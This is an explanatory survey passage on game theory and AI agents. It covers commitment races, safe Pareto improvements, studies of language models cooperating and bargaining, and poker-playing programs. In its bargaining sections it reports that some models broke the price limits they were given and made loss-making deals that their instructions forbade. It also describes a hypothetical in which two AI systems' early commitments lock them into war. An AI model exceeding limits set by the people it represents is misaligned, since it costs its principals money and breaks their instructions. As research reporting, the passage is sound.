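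*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and may do so before they have thought carefully. Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability *p* that the other driver is committing at the same moment. Committing earns an average of 5 − 14*p*, and waiting earns 3 − 2*p* if both swerve when neither has committed. Committing is therefore better whenever *p* is below 1/6, so two drivers who both think *p* is lower than that will both commit and crash.

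Fair-minded agents can have the same problem. In one example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies, which they define as anyone who demands more than a fair share. One uses the Nash solution to set that limit, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

One objection is that capable systems would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the advantage of moving first pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Another objection is that people seldom ruin themselves this way, but people can't bind themselves by editing their own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution in 2025, but it now opens with a note from its author about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

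### Making conflict cheaper without agreeing on what is fair

Two drivers in Chicken could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects a payoff of 5, and will refuse. If both drivers are this confident, no agreement will look like an improvement to both.

A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this difficulty. It changes the game so that every party does at least as well as it would have in the original, however they would have played it. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with the example of two countries that both claim a desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the land and whether to arm. By default both commissions would arm, and if both made demands there would be a war.

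The countries can instead tell their commissions to leave the army at home but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make it in the same way, but nobody dies if they clash. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to Chicken with a "token game". Each player says "dare" or "swerve", and both have committed in advance to how they will act on the resulting pair of words.

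| Player 1, player 2 | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so each player's ranking of its options, and of gambles over them, is unchanged. No player does worse than in the original game in any row. The extra value comes from an option that player 2 would never normally choose, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. For "dare, swerve", player 2 takes this option and player 1 transfers 3 to player 2. For "dare, dare", the players hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve.

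Another version lets programs renegotiate after their demands clash. At the loading bay, A's demand for 1 and B's demand for 0.77 left both with nothing. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a method that would leave each party no worse off than if it had given in completely. A would then get at least 0.77 and B at least 0.70.

The agenda also lists ways safe Pareto improvements could fail. An agent may demand more once conflict is less damaging, so its partner may refuse to take part. The agents may want different improvements, and would then have to bargain over which to use. An agent that has already made a crude commitment may be unable to adopt such an improvement.

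### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts directly. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games:

- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players name a price, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
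- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.
- In the *public goods game*, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot.

For mediators and contracts, each model wrote a proposal and the players voted on which to use. The researchers also simulated selection, in which the models that scored best became more common. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

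| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own partners' histories | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' histories only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, although their proof for reputation requires the longer histories. Universal defection is still an equilibrium too, so the ranking reflects how well these models use the mechanisms.

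Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with a newcomer with no record, and more information about the past made the results worse. Contracts were easier because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good for a player as defecting, whatever the others did.

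A contract can secure the whole gain from cooperation and still divide it unevenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The software also enforced every agreement perfectly and at no cost, an advantage that contracts and mediators would not always have outside the experiment. All the models tested are now well behind the best available.

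### What each mechanism requires the agents to share

| Mechanism | What the agents must share | Are observable actions enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | A code and enough common interest | No |
| Repetition | A view of each other's actions | Yes |
| Reputation | Identities and a record of past actions | Only if agents can watch each other's dealings |
| Mediator | A trusted third party and an understanding of its plan | Perhaps, if they can try delegating and see what happens |
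| Contract | Terms that both read the same way, and enforcement | No |
| Reading code | A programming language and proof of which code will run | No |
| Safe Pareto improvement | A description of the game and conditional commitments | No |

The two mechanisms that did best in CoopEval rely on written plans or terms, which the models could all read because they share English. Agents without a common language would have to start with repeated interaction. For example, two warehouse robots could take turns carrying each other's boxes, beginning with light ones so that an unreturned favour wastes little effort. Each would still need to recognise what the other counts as a favour, or an honest exchange could look like cheating.

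## How do language models bargain with one another?

Two language models that both write English can make offers without first working out a shared language. If they still bargain badly, agents with no common language will probably do worse. Researchers have run tens of thousands of negotiations with language models. Most had several rounds of offers, whereas the Bargaining Table has a single silent move.

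### Three ways to score a deal

Suppose a manufacturer can make heaters for $30 each, and a shop can sell exactly 80 of them for $60 each. Their agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they don't agree, both companies get nothing. The best quantity is 80, which produces a *joint surplus* (the total gain over having no deal) of 80 × ($60 − $30) = $2,400. The payment determines only how the companies split this surplus.

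| Outcome | Shop's gain | Manufacturer's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 heaters for $3,000 | $1,800 | $600 | $2,400 |
| 60 heaters for $2,700 | $900 | $900 | $1,800 |
| 80 heaters for $5,000 | −$200 | $2,600 | $2,400 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one agent, a manufacturer, could sell another, a shop, 80 heaters for $3,000, 80 for $5,000, or 60 for $2,700. The *deal rate* counts all three contracts as equally successful. Joint surplus, the two agents' combined gain, is highest when they trade 80 heaters, even at $5,000, a price the shop should refuse. The manufacturer gains more by selling 60 heaters for $2,700 than 80 for $3,000, although the smaller order lowers the joint surplus by $600.

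These measures can also rank pairs of agents differently. A pair that agrees on 60 heaters ten times out of ten has a perfect deal rate but gets only 75% of the possible joint surplus. A pair that agrees on 80 heaters nine times and fails once gets 90%.

If agents bargain only over the price of a single item, any price that both can accept produces the same joint surplus. Researchers can then measure only how often the agents reach a deal and how they split the gain.

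### High deal rates, unequal shares

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on price bargaining with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, some as the buyer and some as the seller. The benchmark gave each model the worst price it could accept, but not its opponent's. In a third of the negotiations no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal.

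The opponent was a fixed program with a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Formulas decided its offers, and GPT-5.2 only put them into words. The test isn't quite two models bargaining, but every model faced the same opponents, so differences in the results come from the models tested.

The table shows some results for negotiations in which a deal was possible. The last column counts a failed negotiation as a share of zero, so it equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share per deal. Zhang and colleagues call this figure "surplus efficiency", but it measures one side's share, not the joint surplus.

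| Agent | Deal rate | Average share per deal | Average share, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The simple rule moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit with every offer. It reached as many deals as any model, which suggests that a high deal rate proves little. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini reached a deal at least 95.1% of the time (the study's text gives the lowest rate as 93.4%). Among the models that reached a deal at least 97% of the time, the average share still ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

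Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining types by how their offers moved, how often they were the side that accepted, and how much they gained:

- *Anchor-and-hold* agents open with a demanding price and stay close to it.
- *Anchor-and-concede* agents open in the same way but then give ground.
- *Balanced* agents stay nearer the middle.
- *Accepters* readily take the other side's offer.
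- *Refusers* often end up without a deal.

Each model stayed the same type against different kinds of opponents, but its type did not predict whether it would stay within its own limit. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible, but sometimes broke its limit when no deal was possible. Doubao stayed within its limit even though it compromised quickly.

### Why useful hints made the models do worse

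Some opponents wrote messages that revealed their stance, while others made offers by the same formulas but wrote uninformative messages. All 13 models won a smaller share when the messages were informative, although they could have done equally well against both kinds of opponent by ignoring the messages. The loss ranged from 0.9 cents per dollar of possible gain for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine of the models.

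Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the models conceding too much after friendly messages and becoming brittle bargainers under pressure. In the simulator, a conciliatory opponent lowers its demands faster, so a friendly message was a reason to wait for a better price, but the models seem to have been friendly in return. The loss was smaller when the researchers used real product prices from Amazon, perhaps because the models then had a market price to base their offers on.

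Claude Opus 4.7 used definite facts about its opponent much better than probabilities when bargaining. Researchers gave it the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible limits, levels of urgency and stances at every round, but this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a calculated best strategy. Telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the whole gap.

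Knowing what the other side wants may not be enough for a model to bargain well when a deal involves more than price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models bargain over several features of a deal and told some of them what the other side wanted. The informed models understood this information and often offered what their partner valued, but they did not consistently ask for something valuable in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

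### Slow agreement between a buyer and a seller

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a more complicated version of the heater deal. The production cost was $30 and the retail price $60. Demand was uncertain, averaging either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knew which average applied. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with messages in English, for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduced a deal's value, as in Rubinstein's model.

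The researchers compared the models with a calculated equilibrium in which each side draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. In that equilibrium, if the buyer goes first, the two agree in the first round. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts the opening offer, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

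Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all. Liang and Xu grouped them by capability:

| Agents | Deal rate | Rounds | Joint surplus, ignoring delay | Joint surplus after delay | Deals that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
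| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The models found good contracts, but slowly. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between what the two kinds of buyer need. That quantity suits neither kind, so productive bargaining began a round late. The flagship models took longest because they kept exchanging proposals until they had better terms, while the baseline models settled sooner for worse ones.

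Delay reduced the joint surplus to two-thirds of what was possible, but this result depends on the assumption that each round sharply reduces the value of a deal. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test. It would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer.

The loss-making deals are a more practical concern, since every agent had instructions to refuse them. They came almost entirely from two older models that do not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such a deal in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%.

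### Does the stronger model take a larger share?

Pairing different models shows how they bargain with one another better than pairing each with a copy of itself. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 buy from and sell to one another over 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. OpenAI's o3 took the largest average share of the surplus in both roles, with 77.0% as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price.

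Despite bargaining hard, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 95.6% as a seller and 98.0% as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then lowered its price quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it had both the lowest buyer's share (24.3%) and the lowest buyer's deal rate (86.4%).

A strong partner can also push a weaker one into a bad deal. When no price suited both sides and o3 was buying, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time.

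Liang and Xu found a similar advantage within one company's models. GPT-5.2 took 64.8% of the surplus when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 52.3% when buying from it. Between companies, the result depended much more on whether a model was buying or selling. The table shows the buyer's share for each pairing of three flagship models, including pairings of a model with itself.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
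|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer, but it got the best terms of any buyer from every seller. A company that tested it only as a buyer would badly misjudge how well it sells. If the models swapped roles equally often, Gemini would average about 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen, and GPT-5.2 would average 54% against Qwen.

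The patience the researchers assigned to each side affected the split more than the choice of model did. In these mixed pairs, buyers' average share was 80.6% when delay was much more costly for the seller, and 46.1% when it was much more costly for the buyer. The equilibrium shares are 91.4% and 13.1%, so the models responded to patience but stayed closer to an even split.

The outcome of a negotiation can depend more on the agent being asked for money than on the agent asking. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent held $100 and another asked for some of it on behalf of a cause. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave away, while the asker's identity explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents,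 the figures were 22% and 4%.

The holder gains nothing by agreeing, so this is not a trade, but the study shows how easily training can create a weak bargainer. After the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 conversations in which it played the persuader, the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. Those conversations contained almost no refusals of a request.

### Do people notice that they have the weaker agent?

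In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how each agent interviewed the employee it represented, received a $100 budget and then traded without asking for approval. The company ran four copies of the market and carried out the trades from one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

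Two of the four copies of the market used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the same items, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same buyer, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

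The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, a modest preference for Opus could have gone undetected.

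The owners answered the survey, so it doesn't tell us whether Haiku recognised that it was losing. Sadab and colleagues recorded their agents' private reasoning, which comes closer to answering that question. When a holder identified the other side's message as an attempt at persuasion in its reasoning, its odds of giving money on that turn were about a third lower. Recognising pressure may help an agent resist it, though an agent already inclined to refuse may also be more likely to comment on the pressure.

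Telling the agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales in *Project Deal*. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The main problem in *Project Swap* was that the agents had too little information about what their owners wanted, which better bargaining could not fix. After a five-minute chat, an agent could predict which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

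### Alike in competition, unlike in cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved much alike in auctions and other competitive games, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. They also scored similarly on coordination games, from 0.62 to 0.85. But in games such as a prisoner's dilemma repeated ten times, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

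The developer predicted cooperation better than the model's size or generation, but rates also changed greatly from one version to the next:

| Developer | Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two Haiku 4.5 versions | 39–40% |
| Anthropic | Four larger models | 69–72% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50%, 39%, 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8%, 29%, 57% |

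A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a very different partner, while Google's Flash models changed in the opposite direction.

Models with similar averages can also behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

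The comparison has a serious weakness because the models did not all face the same opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and played each combination of game and strategy once. The other 16 also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% after its opponent had defected, so its average depends heavily on which opponents it met. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case, so differences in opponents cannot explain the whole gap. Cooperation also depends on the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four larger Anthropic models that cooperated about 70% of the time here, but it almost always defected in CoopEval's unrepeated games.

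When 16 models played one another and had to demand shares of a fixed sum, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% and did not depend on how often they cooperated. A developer would therefore need to test bargaining and cooperation separately.

### What shared English leaves untested

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages, so the agents could only make numerical offers and accept or reject them. The deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the joint surplus, ignoring delay, fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Conversation seems to add only a little once both sides understand the offers.

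But these agents still shared a language, because both had read the same rules and profit formulas in English and knew which number was the quantity and which was the payment. Agents without a common language would have to learn all this from each other's behaviour. None of these experiments measures how long that would take or how many deals they would lose in the process.

The other studies give their agents similar help. Bergemann and colleagues provided separate commands for making an offer, accepting it and sending a message, so that no agent could mistake a remark about a price for a binding offer. Anthropic let its agents negotiate freely in English, but they were all versions of Claude. We can therefore learn little from differences in bargaining style between these models about how agents would cope with different concepts or codes.

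Liang and Xu's records contain a few small misunderstandings of this kind. In four negotiations, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit where the contract called for the total payment. For 80 heaters at $40 each, that would mean writing $40 instead of $3,200. The researchers could see what the agent meant and corrected the figures afterwards, but if two companies' software had carried out the contract automatically, the companies would have had a dispute.

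## What does poker test, and what does it leave out?

Researchers have long used poker to test how well AI systems handle hidden information and interpret what others do. Poker is an odd source of evidence about cooperation, because players communicate mainly through their bets and every chip one player wins comes from another. The bargaining agents, by contrast, could explain themselves in English, and both sides could gain from a deal.

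### Why researchers chose poker

By the late 1990s, programs could play chess and draughts at championship level, largely by searching huge numbers of positions. In *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) wanted a game with more in common with financial trading and business negotiations. In poker, opponents' cards are hidden and the next cards are dealt at random. Players have to manage risk and allow for deception, and strong players also model each opponent and exploit their habits.

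The best-known version of poker is Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages. Players bet before the first shared cards appear and again after each stage. On each turn a player can *fold* (give up the hand), *call* (match the current bet) or *raise*. The best five-card hand among the remaining players wins the pot. In no-limit games, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Two players must put in chips before the betting starts. The larger of these forced bets, the *big blind*, is the usual unit for measuring winnings.

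In an example from Billings and colleagues, a player has a 20% chance of holding the better hand when the only opponent bets $20, bringing the pot to $100. Calling wins $100 one time in five and loses $20 the other four times, for an average gain of $4. If the bet brought the pot to only $60, calling would lose $4 on average. The hard part is estimating the 20%, which depends on how often this opponent bets with a weak hand.

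### Bluffing with three cards

In 1950, Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced the game to something a person can solve by hand:

1. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3.
2. The first player either bets one more chip or passes.
3. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can also pass or can bet, in which case the first player calls or folds.
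4. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

Nobody should fold a 3 or call with a 1. Betting with a 2 gains nothing, because a sensible opponent will call only with a 3. That leaves five decisions. In equilibrium, the first player can choose any bluffing rate *α* from 0 to 1/3, and that choice fixes the player's other two rates.

| Decision | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|
| First player bets with a 1 (a bluff) | *α* |
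| First player bets with a 3 | 3*α* |
| First player passes with a 2, then calls a bet | *α* + 1/3 |
| Second player bets with a 1 after a pass (a bluff) | 1/3 |
| Second player calls a bet with a 2 | 1/3 |

With these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage came from having to act first.

Suppose the first player always bets with a 3 and bets with a 1 a third of the time. The second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. The first player was equally likely to receive the 1 or the 3, so the probability of a 3 is now 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the second player does equally well either way. Always calling would be better if the first player bluffed more often, and always folding would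 be better if the first player bluffed less often.

The bet is therefore evidence of a 3, at odds of three to one, although the players never agreed on a meaning for it. The odds come from what each player stands to win and lose. Announcing "I have a 3" would be cheap talk, and the opponent would have no reason to believe it. The size of the bet also affects what it means. Kuhn found that if the bet is twice the initial stake, there is an equilibrium with no bluffing, in which only a player with a 3 bets.

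Poker players do not need to follow the same convention. A first player with *α* = 1/3 always bets with a 3, so a pass rules out that card. If *α* = 0, a pass reveals nothing, because the first player never bets at the start. The second player does not need to know which value the first player uses, because the strategy in the table earns an average of 1/18 of a chip against both. In the lantern game, by contrast, players with opposite codes failed every time. Poker players must still understand the same rules and both try to win chips.

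### Learning from regret

Texas hold'em is far too large to solve by hand. Most strong programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which works roughly like this:

1. The program starts with a random strategy and plays a hand against copies of itself.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done against the others' current strategies.
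3. It adds each difference to a running total for that action, the action's *regret*.
4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored one point more, and scissors two points more. In a common version of the method, the player would next choose paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The opponent is adjusting too, so both strategies may keep changing, but each player's average strategy over all rounds approaches one-third for each option.

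Abou Risk (2009), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent*, defines a player's average regret after *T* games as

(1/*T*) × max over *s* of Σ [*u*(*s*, *o*ₜ) − *u*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ)]

where *u* is the player's payoff, *s*ₜ is the strategy it used in game *t*, and *o*ₜ is what the opponents used. The formula compares the player's results with those of the best single strategy *s* in hindsight. In a two-player zero-sum game, as both players' average regret falls towards zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

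Equilibrium play in such games guarantees that a poker program at least breaks even on average against any opponent, if the players take turns going first. The program may win less than it could, because it doesn't try to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

### What a third player changes

Abou Risk uses a three-player game to show how this guarantee fails. Each player puts in one chip and secretly chooses heads or tails. If all three match, they take their chips back. If only two match, those two take back their own chips and split the third player's.

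If everyone tosses a fair coin, the players are in equilibrium and break even on average. If two of them instead always choose heads, the third, still tossing a coin, loses a chip whenever it lands tails, or half a chip per round on average. The other two may not have agreed on anything, since both could simply like heads.

Independent players can also choose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller works out a different one and takes a place in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced. Private conventions can therefore be a problem even in a purely competitive game when there are more than two players. In some three-player versions of Kuhn's game,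 one player can also shift profit from one opponent to the other without changing its own.

Regret minimisation is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in these games, but it can still produce strong players. Abou Risk used it to build the programs that did best at three-player hold'em in a 2009 competition.

### Pluribus

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It first learned a rough strategy for the whole game by playing copies of itself, without data from human games. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. To make the game manageable, the program considered only a few bet sizes and treated similar hands as the same.

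During play, Pluribus searched for a better strategy for its current situation. It assumed that each player, itself included, could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the rough strategy, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. Before acting, it also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold. This kept its bets from giving away its hand, as they would if it bet only with its best hand.

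Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, took turns playing Pluribus in groups of five. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

The researchers excluded collusion, in which some players cooperate at the expense of others whom the rules are meant to protect. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they asked the professionals not to collude and identified them only by aliases. The five copies of Pluribus could not work together deliberately, because the program didn't know who its opponents were and never adapted to them. The result therefore provides a lot of evidence about playing poker with strangers, but almost none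 about cooperating with them.

### When two players are allies

Poker players sometimes cooperate. Abou Risk describes how two colluding players can trap a third between their raises when one of them has a strong hand, or secretly tell each other their cards. The rules forbid both, but tournament players accept a tacit form of cooperation. When a player with few chips bets them all, several opponents may call and then, without any prior agreement, stop betting against one another, because this makes it more likely that one of them will knock that player out.

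Researchers also study team versions of poker in which two allies share their winnings and play against a third player. The coin game shows what such allies gain from a plan, and the table gives their combined average result per round.

| What the allies can do | Allies' result |
|---|---|
| Follow a secret list of random sides that they agreed on beforehand | +1/2 |
| Choose independently, against an opponent who has worked out their habits | 0 at best |
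| Follow clashing habits, with one always choosing heads and the other tails | −1/2 |

With the secret list, the allies always match each other, and the opponent matches them only half the time. Without it, they can match reliably only by being predictable, and then the opponent can match them too. If they toss separate coins, they are unpredictable but choose different sides half the time. When they differ, the opponent always matches one of them and takes half of the other's chip. So the list is worth half a chip per round more than the best result they can guarantee without it.

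Allies who first meet at the table cannot easily make up for this. In the pure coordination games of earlier sections, partners could use their first success as a precedent. In poker, the opponent watches the same rounds and can follow the precedent too.

The same problem arises when allies use bets as signals. In Abou Risk's three-player version of Kuhn's game, the pack contains a ten, a jack, a queen and a king, and each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose the first ally bets one chip, the opponent calls, and the second ally holds the queen. There are three possibilities:

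- If the first ally has the ten and the opponent has the jack, calling leaves the allies 5 chips better off than folding, because the queen wins a pot they would otherwise lose.
- If the opponent has the king, calling wastes 1 chip.
- In every other case the allies win the same amount whether the second one calls or folds.

The second ally therefore needs to know how the first one bluffs. If the first ally bets with kings and bluffs with tens, the second should call with the queen as long as the opponent calls with a jack more than a fifth as often as with a king. If the first ally bluffs with jacks instead, the second should fold, since calling can only waste a chip. The allies could switch between these two codes according to a secret list, and the opponent would see the same bet each time without knowing which code applied. Two programs from different developers, with no such list, would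 have to guess each other's code from play that the opponent can also see.

Larger games such as Leduc hold'em, which adds a shared card and a second round of betting, give allies more chances to signal. But a bet that helps a partner may also help the opponent.

### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program whose strategy is close to equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools, and the researchers adjusted the results for luck.

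| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 |
| Program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Program that acts at random | −284.9 |

Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands in their usual games, so a loss of 16 is heavy. But it is much smaller than GPT-4's loss less than three years earlier. It is also close to the 19.4 that Slumbot, the 2018 champion poker program, lost to GTO Wizard AI in a 2022 match. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the gap may have shrunk further.

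Some of the mistakes were basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by thinking that two cards of different suits had the same suit, or the reverse. The models also focused on the cards they held and did not plan for all the hands they might have held. GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening raise only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent could have guessed what it had.

GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not fully punish such habits. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock will break even on average against someone who chooses at random, but will lose every time to someone who notices the pattern. The models would probably do worse against a strong opponent that adapted.

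Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that models sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In one hand, a small Qwen model correctly concluded that it should fold, then raised. The researchers trained a similar model, Qwen2.5-7B, to consult a *solver*, a program that calculates near-equilibrium moves. Their system, ToolPoker, played nearly as well as the equilibrium-based programs. Over 100 games against one of these programs, the model's loss fell from 101 chips to 5 in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, and from 68.5 to 3 in Leduc hold'em.

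A hundred games are too few to measure small differences, but the improvement is large. Most of the poker skill comes from the solver. Agents that have to cooperate can't rely on a solver in the same way, because one agent may calculate a different equilibrium from the one its partner expects.

### Can a few thousand hands show which model is best?

Other tests have the models play against each other. In PokerBattle.ai, nine models played no-limit hold'em for five days, with a big blind of $20. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* reports that OpenAI's o3 came first with a profit of $36,691. Feedbagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists profits of $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok, and says that each player played 3,799 hands.

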